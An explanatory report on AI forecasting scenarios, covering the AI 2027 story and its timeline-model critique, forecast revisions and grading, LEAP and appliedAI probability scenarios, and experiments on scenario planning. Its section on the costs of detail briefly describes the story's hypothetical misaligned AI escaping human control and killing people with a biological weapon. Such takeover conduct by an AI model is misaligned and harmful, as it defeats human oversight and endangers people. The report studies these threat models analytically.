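The game starts at the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. The designers chose this moment because they consider it the last point where their story is close to a robust prediction. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme moves. Most runs end with superintelligence. The AI follows human intentions in only some runs, and sometimes the governments hardly react and leave power to the leading company. Every run has had cyberattacks, some have had an invasion of Taiwan, and a few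 have escalated to a world war.

As in Intelligence Rising, the rules and the starting position explain part of this. Players begin with a superhuman programmer, so the exercise can't show whether anyone will build one by 2027, and unsurprisingly most players reach superintelligence. The runs are more informative about what happens next. Taiwan is invaded in some runs but not in others, which shows an author who has to choose one course of events that either could happen. The project gives no count of the outcomes.

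### A workshop for writing scenarios

In January 2024, when work on *AI 2027* was just starting, Lifland and others held a workshop where participants wrote their own scenarios. In the first session, each person wrote a story in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. In the second, groups of three reviewed, discussed and revised their stories. The third session was for free discussion and more revision, and then the organisers asked for feedback.

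In the group review, participants asked themselves when they would expect superintelligence if they had seen a colleague's story come true up to a given stage. They answered similar questions about the chances of humanity losing control and of a good future. Suppose someone expects superintelligence in 2038, but would expect it in 2031 if the first two stages of a story came true. Those stages then contain something worth watching for, because it bears on the date.

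Nearly all of the 23 survey respondents said the workshop was a good use of their time, and six agreed to share their scenarios. They generally got more out of the writing than the discussion, so the organisers suggested spending more of the day on writing. Lifland thought the workshop was useful mostly because it made people do something they had already wanted to do. The survey did not measure whether anyone's forecasts improved.

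Dean and a colleague later ran a version of the workshop for an AI safety group at Harvard, with two hours of reading and discussion followed by four hours alternating between silent writing and small-group discussion. They no longer had participants make forecasts based on one another's stories, and thought the workshop was better for it, although those forecasts were what connected the stories to dates. Instead, they asked participants to predict AI's scores on seven benchmarks by 31 January 2025. That was too many for the time available, and they would have preferred about three.

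### What detail is good for

Anyone writing a story about an international project to build AGI has to decide who keeps the model and who can switch it off, while a call for such a project can leave both open. Similarly, a policy paper could recommend "a pause of adequate length" without anyone noticing how hard it is to make one politically realistic. *AI 2027* shows this difficulty in its slowdown ending, where the pause lasts two or three months, which might not be enough to make AI safe. A version with a longer pause was attempted, but it was hard to find political assumptions that made it realistic, and the published ending has the short one.

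Detail also forces authors to commit to specific claims. The team did not know what goals a disloyal AI would have, so it listed hypotheses and wrote the most likely into the story. *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a rival scenario written in three days, includes some details that its author no longer fully endorsed by the time it was published, because writing them down had prompted further research.

Kokotajlo told Sun, in *daniel kokotaljo*, that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point. When he and others wrote stories about the future for a contest, some described a day in a character's life, while he wrote a timeline with dates. Dates and numbers let readers check a story as it goes along.

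### What detail costs

Every added detail makes the story less probable. Lifland told Filan that Kokotajlo still saw about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, and that the authors saw perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that the AI would have the exact goals it has in the story. The other figures below are invented, and each is conditional on the earlier events having happened.

| Step in the story | Chance of this step | Chance of the story so far |
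|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by the end of 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| China has stolen the leading model | 50% | 10% |
| The committee votes to race on | 60% | 6% |
| The AI has exactly the goals described | 15% | 0.9% |
| It kills people with a biological weapon in 2030 | 20% | 0.18% |

The complete story has about a one in 550 chance of coming true. The general claim that AI could escape human control must be at least as probable, because it is true whenever the story is. But a reader who can picture the memo, the vote and the weapon may find the story more believable, an effect that psychologists have studied in experiments.

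The authors reply that the story stands for a class of similar futures. Lifland agreed with Filan that the date, the way progress accelerates and the general amount of upheaval were meant to be realistic, but that many of the concrete details were unlikely, as they would be in any account of what actually happens. In the example, suppose the class leaves out the theft and the weapon and includes any goals that conflict with people's, which have a 70% chance. Its probability is then 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 8.4%, more than forty times that of the full story.

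This is a good answer as long as the authors say in advance which features define the class. Otherwise, they can count almost any troubled future with powerful AI as a success. Lifland named some of these features, saying that the team tried to write what it thought most likely about timing, misalignment and government involvement. But a reader can't tell from the story that the memo is an incidental detail and the misalignment is part of the forecast.

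A story that follows the most likely course at every step will have too few strange events. If each month has a 3% chance of something very strange, most likely nothing strange happens in any one month, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or 67%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few, but adding more would have given critics more improbable details to attack.

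The year in the title caused the most confusion. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved to 2028 by publication and that others on the team expected a later date. The team kept 2027 because it was still the mode of his forecast, the single most likely year, and because moving the story would have been a nuisance. Alexander suggests reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a one-in-five chance that things move at least this fast.

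### The quarrel over the timeline model

The team published several forecasts with the story. The most criticized one estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any programming task that the best engineer at a leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler version, by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, extended the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. This length started at 15 minutes in 2025, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. In somewhat under half of the simulations the doubling time stayed constant, and in about as many each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The model then sped up progress in all the simulations to account for AI's help with research.

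In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who blogs under the pseudonym titotal, showed how much the timeline models depend on the shrinking doubling time. The shrinking makes the task length infinite after a fixed period, as in the OECD's fastest projection. Here that period is 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, wherever the curve starts. For a superhuman coder, Jurkovic required a task length of 1.5 working months and Lifland ten working years. Without the extra speed-up from AI's help, the results are as follows.

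| Task length at the start | Task length required | Doublings | Time if the doubling time is constant | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

In the last column, starting with an AI 60 billion times further back delays the forecast arrival by only eight months. Because the forecast depends so little on how good AI is today, measurements of today's AI can't give it much support.

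titotal had several other objections.

- Run backwards, the model implied that AI research was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped it up by 3% to 30%.
- The more complex version of the model described a curve fitted to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the simulations used the forecasters' own estimates instead.
- A graph that the authors circulated as a picture of their forecast did not come from the model. Its caption had each doubling getting 15% easier, not 10%.
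- Six different curves could each claim to fit the measurements. They put a superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes that many curves fit the data and that a programming error had caused the model's poor fit to the past. Correcting that error alone moved the median date by about nine months. The team also made other corrections, some prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of its own. With all the corrections, the median of the simpler version under Lifland's assumptions moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid each critic $500 under its scheme for rewarding people who found mistakes.

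It kept the shrinking doubling time for two reasons. If AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its task length will be infinite, and a constant doubling time never gets there. Also, a programmer who can manage a 1,000-year project needs few new skills for a 2,000-year one, whereas going from one minute to two may take many. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomes titotal's points but argues that some demand too close a match with past data.

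The argument from infinity shows that doublings must speed up at some point if AI is to outdo people at everything, but not that the speed-up had begun at 15 minutes or that 10% was the right rate. Those two assumptions bring the date forward by 16 months under Jurkovic's requirement and by three years under Lifland's. Lifland told Filan that the shape of this curve was perhaps the biggest limitation of the approach. He sets it mainly by his own sense of how much harder one task is than another.

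titotal also objected to basing life decisions on such models, and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. The authors replied that people can't avoid assuming something. A student deciding whether to spend three years at law school is betting on when AGI arrives, with or without a number. They, too, favour plans that hold up under uncertainty, and say that this has to include the possibility that AGI comes soon. On that last point the two sides are closer than the titles of their articles suggest.

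Correcting the timeline model did little to undermine the story, which had never relied on it for much support. Lifland told Filan that the forecast came late, when moving the events by a year would have required a lot of rewriting, and that it mainly explained the team's reasoning. The 2027 date originally came from Kokotajlo's judgement that AI in 2024 lacked little except the ability to work steadily on long tasks.

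### How the dates moved

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the authors' median dates for AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
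| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Several newspapers overstated the delay because they compared the old forecast's most likely year with the new forecast's median. Kokotajlo's median had moved by between two and three years.

The forecast then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone was mid-2028, compared with late 2029 three months before.

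*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, again gave slightly earlier dates and used a method that relies less on task length. The method uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone at about May 2028. If the present uplift were only 1.04, roughly his lower bound, reaching the milestone would take almost nine doublings, until the spring of 2030.

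The new method is easier to argue with because a company can try to measure how much AI helps its staff. Kokotajlo was also somewhat more confident because estimates based on uplift, revenue and task length gave him nearly the same date. But he had guessed the important inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledge in the update that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

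The authors also changed what they forecast. Their dates now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. If a government does slow it down, nobody will be able to score those dates.

### Grading the pace

For each numerical prediction, the authors estimate how fast the world has moved compared with their story. Progress that took 16 months instead of the predicted 12 would have a pace of 75%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put the overall pace at about 65%, though individual results varied widely.

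| Measure | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success | A typical path in the model that fits the story | 104% of that pace |
| The same | The path on the published graph | 66% of that pace |

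The two results for task length show why the faulty graph mattered. A reader who took the graph for the forecast would conclude that AI was well behind schedule, although it was on time when measured against the model.

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. It is an average over categories of prediction, while averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. There is a good reason to group the predictions, since seven of the 15 concern computing power, but the choice changes the result by up to 19 percentage points.

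AI's effect on the speed of research lowered the grade. The authors had overestimated how much AI was helping at the start of 2025, before METR published an experiment in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. Their estimate for late 2025 was close to their original estimate for the start of the year. The AI Futures Project commented that the initial overestimate arguably makes the grade too harsh. It is still an error in the scenario, however.

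The latest grading, in the August update, puts AI progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. This does not necessarily mean that AI had been catching up with the scenario, because the grading had also changed. It no longer included some older predictions, such as the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which the scenario had done badly, and it now had separate estimates of research speed-up for public and internal models. The scenario's largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, although according to the update, the survey used to measure this may have been a poor choice.

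A slower pace delays late events more than early ones. In the story, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence spans 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 70% to 90%, superintelligence would arrive between the spring of 2028 and the spring of 2029. These dates assume a constant pace, but the authors expect investment in computing power and staff to grow more slowly in a few years. Allowing for that slowdown, they estimated in February that the whole rise would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

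### Events that came true

In February the AI Futures Project found that most of its qualitative predictions for 2025 were on pace. As predicted, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants, but few people used them. Programming agents did much better and began to change the profession. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the real lead was two months at most.

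Some of these successes were easy. The authors admit that one passage, on how companies train models to follow a written list of principles, was already true when they published it. Others are open to dispute. A reader of the AI Futures Project's grading pointed out that Agent-1, the story's central model in late 2025, seemed on the published graph to need a task length of at least 40 hours at 80% success. The grader had matched the role Agent-1 played rather than its abilities, and the reader asked how events built around it could count as mostly correct when no model with those abilities existed.

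The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found the same mixture in 2026. The authors consider the story's section for early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", was more of a miss. China had not, as far as the authors could tell, merged its AI projects into one national effort, and OpenAI and Anthropic had not reached the level of security that the story gives OpenBrain. The story's six-month gap between the best American and Chinese models was about right.

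The more likely an event was anyway, the less a correct prediction of it should raise confidence in the story. Suppose a reader gives a future like *AI 2027* a 20% chance, and thinks AI agents had a 95% chance of becoming much better at programming in that future and an 85% chance in the others. Once the agents have improved, the 20% should rise only to 22%. The OECD's *Progress Continues* scenario, for example, would also have led a reader to expect the improvement.

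The authors have graded their own predictions and published a spreadsheet so that others can check the numbers. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, run by someone with no connection to them, gives each prediction a page with evidence for and against it and one of six verdicts, from "Confirmed" to "Not Yet Testable". AI agents gather the evidence every week, and the owner approves each change of verdict. The tracker is only partly independent, because it uses the authors' own grading as one of its reference points.

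Neither grading has yet covered the events that set *AI 2027* apart from milder scenarios. The theft of the leading model, the runaway acceleration of research and the committee's vote all happen in 2027 in the story.

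## Scenarios written so that probabilities can be attached

A story as detailed as *AI 2027* is so unlikely to happen exactly as written that its probability isn't much use. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, and the appliedAI Institute in Germany have each written three much broader scenarios and attached percentages to them.

Dividing 100% among a set of scenarios only makes sense if the scenarios do not overlap, together cover every outcome, and come with a rule for deciding which one occurred. Suppose an adviser gives a minister three chances for 2030: 45% that AI does most routine office work, 35% that one company owns the best systems, and 20% that AI progress has stalled. These add up to 100%, but the total is meaningless because the first two could both come true. If the adviser sees a 25% chance of both, the chance of at least one is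 45 + 35 − 25 = 55%, which leaves 45% for futures with neither. A stall can account for at most 20 percentage points of that, so the adviser has left out futures with a combined chance of at least 25%.

Leaving out the stall, the adviser could fix the list by splitting it into four cases: both (25%), only the office work (20%), only the single company (10%) and neither (45%). These add up to 100%, but someone still has to decide in 2030 what counts as "most" office work.

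### LEAP's three speeds of progress

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys monthly for three years. Its members are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from AI companies, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The first survey described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030.

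| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student | Autonomous laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research shrink to months or days |
| Software | About half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, more slowly than most people | Do the dishes as fast as people | Can help in any home or factory |

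The scenarios cover what AI can do, not how widely people use it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable at it as a professional of 2025 and costs no more than that professional would be paid for the same working time. The economists in Boston set no such condition, so they could not tell whether the powerful AI in their scenarios was cheap enough to replace anyone.

The real world will not match any column exactly, so panellists choose the closest one at the end of 2030. This makes the scenarios exclusive and exhaustive, since every future has a closest scenario, but it also makes the outer scenarios very wide. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no option of their own, and that calling so much progress "slow" might pull everyone's answers upwards.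 One of the report's authors replied that the slow scenario covers anything below it, and that more options would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. The author added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

The reply is correct about the logic, but a health service that fears stagnation cannot work out how likely stagnation is from a figure that also includes five years of steady improvement. An experiment with two versions of the survey could test whether the label biased the answers.

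Bouchard also put the chance of reaching even the slow scenario's abilities by 2030 at well under 0.1%. That already looks much too low for software, though not for household robots. By November 2026 the best models could complete tasks amounting to about a week's work with 50% success in METR's tests, although those tasks are tidier than freelance jobs.

### A share of the vote is not a probability

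LEAP asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The average expert's answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, a mistake that titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. An expected share can differ widely from a probability, just as a candidate who expects 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

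In a simplified version of titotal's example, an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks 85% of the panel would vote "rapid" if it happened and 20% would if it didn't, so the average share she expects is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. The organisers score by squared error, which makes 35% her best answer, even though she believes the chance of rapid progress is 23%. If they scored by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the likelier case.

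Probably few respondents worked this out. The question was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it scenario text, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Nobody can tell how many others just gave their own probability of rapid progress. After the criticism, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the new version.

The researchers asked respondents to predict a panel's vote because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, and the vote gives a result to score forecasts against. titotal accepts this reason but would ask respondents both how likely they think each scenario is and how they expect the panel to vote. The first answer would show what they believe about AI, and the organisers could score the second.

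### Probabilities by group, and forecasts that assume a scenario

The Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI's economic effects, published in March 2026, used similar scenarios but asked for probabilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. These are the average answers:

| Group | Respondents | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
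|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 401 | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The study also included 52 AI experts, about half from companies and half from policy organisations. They too considered rapid progress the least likely. The middle half of them gave it a probability of between 5% and 20%, but their answers for slow progress ranged from about 17% to 60%.

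Only 147 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The researchers weighted the economists by experience and region to resemble the group they had invited. But people willing to spend a day on AI forecasts may think differently about AI than those who aren't, and this weighting can't correct for that.

The figures also predate most of the models released in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how LEAP members' forecasts changed between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Members rated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so both groups might now give rapid progress a higher probability.

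The economists forecast the American economy with no assumption about AI, and also on the assumption that each of the three scenarios had come true. These are their median forecasts overall and for the rapid scenario, with growth rates averaged over five years:

| | 2025 | 2030 | 2030 if rapid | 2050 | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
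| Productivity growth per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |

They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth by 2050 if progress was rapid, up from 71% in 2023. The AI experts expected faster growth, reaching 5.3% a year by 2050 in the rapid scenario.

When scenarios don't overlap, the forecasts for each one can be checked against the overall forecast, which should be close to their average weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* lists the economists' forecasts for labour force participation in 2050 as 59.2% after slow progress, 57.0% after moderate and 55.0% after rapid. Their weighted average is 57.6%, reasonably close to the economists' overall forecast of 58.3%. The two need not match exactly, because the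 forecasts are medians across a group. The researchers also checked each respondent's answers for consistency and invited those who had contradicted themselves to revise their answers.

The study's most quoted figure, ten million lost jobs, comes from comparing labor force participation in two scenarios. Participation in 2050 is 4.2 percentage points lower after rapid AI progress than after slow progress, and 4.2% of about 270 million people is 11 million, which the Forecasting Research Institute rounds down. The institute attributes "roughly half" of the fall to AI, though by its own arithmetic the share is 60%. It also warns that a world with rapid AI progress may differ from one with slow progress in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of AI alone.

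The medians don't show how wide the economists' uncertainty was. When the researchers pooled the economists' ranges for the rapid scenario, they found about a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050.

Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) highlights another result, that only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts lies between scenarios. The researchers conclude that experts disagree mainly about what powerful AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it will arrive. This probably overstates the disagreement about economics, because the rapid scenario has no upper limit, and one economist may picture systems that barely qualify while another pictures a superintelligence. The scenario also fixes AI's abilities only for 2030, while the forecasts run to 2050. The calculation therefore counts any disagreement about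 what AI will learn to do after 2030 as a disagreement about economics.

LEAP has since applied the same method to health and happiness. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a survey from June and July 2026, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 after slow progress and 500,000 after rapid progress. The median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress. The median forecast for growth in advanced economies in 2050 was 5% after rapid progress, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. The experts expected little change in world life satisfaction in any scenario.

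Forecasts can also be conditioned on test results, which are narrower than scenarios but don't need a vote to settle whether they have happened. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and what the effects on society would be, if AI systems achieved certain test results.

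### The appliedAI Institute's three projections

appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* is a website for European decision-makers that covers the 36 months from 2026 to 2029. Its "projections" differ only in how fast AI's abilities improve, and the rule is again that one of them will turn out to be the closest description. In the version of 6 August 2026, *Plateau*, with only marginal improvement, had a probability of 5%. *Continued Pace*, with improvement at about the rate of recent years, had 50%. *Accelerated Pace*, in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development, had 45%.

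The percentages are based on four "drivers", each with its own signals. A driver has to be highly uncertain, affect the speed of progress and leave visible traces. The institute left out regulation because it thinks regulation affects how AI is used, not its abilities.

| Driver | Plateau | Continued Pace | Accelerated Pace | Reading in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New designs for AI models | Below 50% on ARC-AGI-2, a test with unfamiliar puzzles | Steady gains from existing designs | Close to human level on the test | 84.6% |
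| AI agents | Unreliable outside narrow tasks | Near 90% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software | Above 95% | 79.2% |
| Automated AI research | Productivity up 10–20% | Up 50–70% | AI writes over 90% of code and runs experiments | At Anthropic, about 90% of code and a 67% gain |
| Humanoid robots | Cost over $50,000 each | Over 50,000 a year by 2028, at $20,000–30,000 | Over 100,000 a year, below $20,000 | 10,000–15,000 shipped in 2025; $30,000–150,000 each |

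AI tools gather the news and draft the readings, and the institute's staff review them, but some readings were out of date. The software score dated from early 2026. The institute was also still using METR's old seven-month doubling time to predict that models would handle two-week tasks by 2029, even though they were already a few months away from handling one-week tasks.

The institute does not use a formula to turn the readings into percentages. It gives *Plateau* 5% because all four drivers show progress, investment is enormous and "no serious AI researcher predicts stagnation". It calls *Continued Pace* the most defensible extrapolation of current trends. For *Accelerated Pace* it cites early signs that AI is improving AI, the scale of investment and the timelines of company heads, who have an interest in sounding confident. Its own table of expert views includes Yann LeCun and Ilya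 Sutskever, who doubt that enlarging today's systems will be enough.

The institute watches for a list of events that would lead it to revise its estimates. For example, it would shift probability towards *Accelerated Pace* if AI passed 90% on three agent tests at once, or if several laboratories reported that AI wrote most of their research code. Persistent failures across the leading models would shift probability towards *Plateau*. The list gives the direction of each shift but not its size, so after the same event one careful reader could move from 45% to 50% and another from 45% to 70%.

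Parts of the list also conflict with the definitions. Commercial use of 50,000 humanoid robots is listed as a sign of *Accelerated Pace*, but the definitions assign that number, reached every year, to *Continued Pace*. A major safety accident is listed as a sign of *Plateau*, presumably because governments would step in, although the institute had excluded regulation from the drivers. And if every update starts a new 36-month period, the forecast never reaches its end date.

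The institute uses its percentages to label its recommendations. It recommends 33 measures, of which 20 are worth taking in any case. Another eight suit both of the faster projections and are labelled 95%, and the remaining five suit only *Accelerated Pace* and are labelled 45%. The 95% is the sum of the two projections' probabilities, 50% and 45%, which can be added because the projections exclude one another. The labels show how likely a government is to need an emergency plan for mass unemployment, but not how much good the plan would do.

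### Fast software, slow robots

Suppose AI in 2030 meets LEAP's rapid description in research, problem-solving and independent action, the moderate one in creativity and the slow one in robotics. If slow scores 1, moderate 2 and rapid 3, this future scores 3, 3, 3, 2, 1. Its gaps from the rapid scenario add up to 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, and its gaps from the moderate scenario add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 4, so rapid is closer. A judge who thinks large gaps should count for more can square the gaps before adding them. The totals are then 5 for rapid and 4 for moderate, so moderate is closer, although only one of the five abilities is at that level.

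LEAP prescribes neither method. It tells respondents that progress may be uneven and asks which scenario fits best overall, so a programmer and a factory manager could describe the same world in the same words and still choose different scenarios. Someone reading the results could see that the two chose differently, but not that robots were the reason.

The rule can also distort how the conditional forecasts are judged. Economists expected skilled trades and industrial jobs to shrink to 8% of the labour force by 2050 if progress was rapid, compared with 11% in their overall forecast. They were assuming robots that can help in any factory. If the panel votes "rapid" because of software progress alone and the industrial jobs survive, the forecast will look wrong even though the scenario it was based on never happened.

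This problem appears in appliedAI's own signals. The share of code that AI writes at Anthropic already fits *Accelerated Pace*, but humanoid robots run for only one to four hours on a charge, and batteries improve by 5–10% a year. At 10% a year, a four-hour battery would last 5.3 hours after 36 months. The institute thinks continuous work requires about eight hours, which would take a new kind of battery.

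A simple fix is to ask about digital and physical abilities separately. Three levels of each give nine combinations, few enough for a survey, and respondents could give "rapid digital, slow physical" its own probability. The OECD describes such a world in its *Digital-Only AI* variant but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

### Should scenarios carry likelihoods at all?

The OECD team and GO-Science chose not to assign probabilities because they consider the uncertainty too deep. The Centre for Future Generations similarly warns in its method that AI's rapid change and its role in its own development make historical comparisons less useful. Without comparable cases, forecasters have little on which to base a percentage, and the AI experts' range of 17% to 60% for slow progress suggests that many of them have no such basis.

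Percentages also leave out the reasons behind them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that forecasters' written explanations disagreed deeply even where they agreed on the direction of AI's effects. Some respondents, for instance, saw the rush to build data centres as a bubble. A written scenario can show how such a bubble would burst, which may help officials recognise the signs.

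Those who favor attaching probabilities reply that readers will supply their own whether or not the scenario writers do. Britain's health department did so when it dropped both of GO-Science's slow-progress scenarios before testing its plans. Because it never had to say how unlikely it thought they were, nobody could object that its estimate was too low. GO-Science also gives a probability without a number when it writes that AI systems will "likely" operate even more autonomously by 2030.

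Stated probabilities can also be instructive when they turn out to be wrong. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 short-term forecasts from its tournament on existential risk, experts and superforecasters did equally well, and both had underestimated AI progress. LEAP's experts seem to be repeating the error. In the spring of 2026 they expected the best task length at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. If the task length at 80% success is still about a fifth of the length at 50%, as it was for GPT-5, the November results imply that it is now more than seven hours. The median expert had expected it to reach eight hours around 2030.

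The three-way forecasts for 2030 will also be scored. A common method adds up the squared errors, so a lower score is better. Someone who gives each scenario a probability of one third gets 0.67 whatever happens. The economists' averages would score 0.45 if progress is moderate, 0.62 if it is slow and 1.11 if it is rapid. A single result can't show whether the economists are good forecasters, so LEAP also asks many smaller questions.

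Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote four scenarios for 2030 and had a workshop of about 20 people forecast specific questions related to them. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers warn against treating the results as authoritative.

A ministry needs a probability only for measures that help in some scenarios and not in others, and even then a rough estimate may be enough. If an emergency retraining scheme costs £10 million to prepare and would save £100 million under rapid progress, preparing it is worth the money if the chance of rapid progress is above 10%. The minister has to judge only whether the chance is above that threshold, so estimates of 15% and 45% lead to the same decision.

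## Experiments on whether scenario exercises improve judgement

A scenario exercise may improve or worsen the estimates behind such decisions, but few researchers have measured its effect. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) reviewed the literature in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* and found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all of which used students as participants. Most of the evidence still comes from business, transport and politics rather than AI.

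### Students, ranges and frames

Paul Schoemaker published the earliest of the three experiments in 1993. MBA students chose a strategic issue and forecast ranges for related figures, such as a company's market share. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. There was no control group, so some of the widening may have come from considering the question a second time.

Wider ranges help people who start out too sure of themselves. Suppose a manager is 90% confident that her company's market share will be between 18% and 22%, and it turns out to be 25%. A range of 12% to 28% would have contained the result, but so would a range of 0% to 100%, which is useless. An experiment therefore has to check whether 90% ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time, rather than only measure how wide they are.

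Schoemaker's explanation is that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. People tend to overestimate how likely a detailed story is, and may even rate two events together as more probable than one of them alone (the conjunction fallacy). A vivid story about a price war can make the manager take seriously the possibility of a very low market share, which offsets her overconfidence.

Kuhn and Sniezek got the opposite result in 1996. They asked psychology students to forecast social trends five decades ahead, such as the murder rate in Chicago. Students who had used one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because of the control group or because the MBA students knew more about their subject.

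The third experiment compared scenario planning with other planning tools, which is the choice most organisations face. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, the tendency to judge a plan that "saves 400 of 1,000 jobs" differently from one that "loses 600". It also improved decision quality more than traditional tools did. But the students rated their own decisions, so this second result may only mean that they felt better about them.

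*Overcoming strategic persistence* provides a more objective test, using a business simulation game in which players had to change their strategy to succeed. Analysing several scenarios helped them to switch by strengthening their belief in a new strategy. The size of the benefit depended on how well they had been doing before. Because the game rewarded change, it could not show whether analysing scenarios also leads people to abandon a strategy that still works.

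### Experts judge thirty-year investments

Phadnis and colleagues ran three workshops with people who make long-range decisions professionally, including heads of freight companies and government planners. The workshops were meant to help American transport agencies choose investments such as ports, railways and highways for the next 30 years. Each expert first said whether the agency should make each investment, and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, which they discussed in a group that morning. After lunch, everyone saw the results for all the scenarios.

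| Host | Answers compared | Measure | Before | After all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State transport department | 343 | Share "highly certain" | 46% | 46% |
| Ocean port | 285 | Average confidence | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| Federal transport agency | 351 | Share choosing the least flexible strategy | 65% | 50% |

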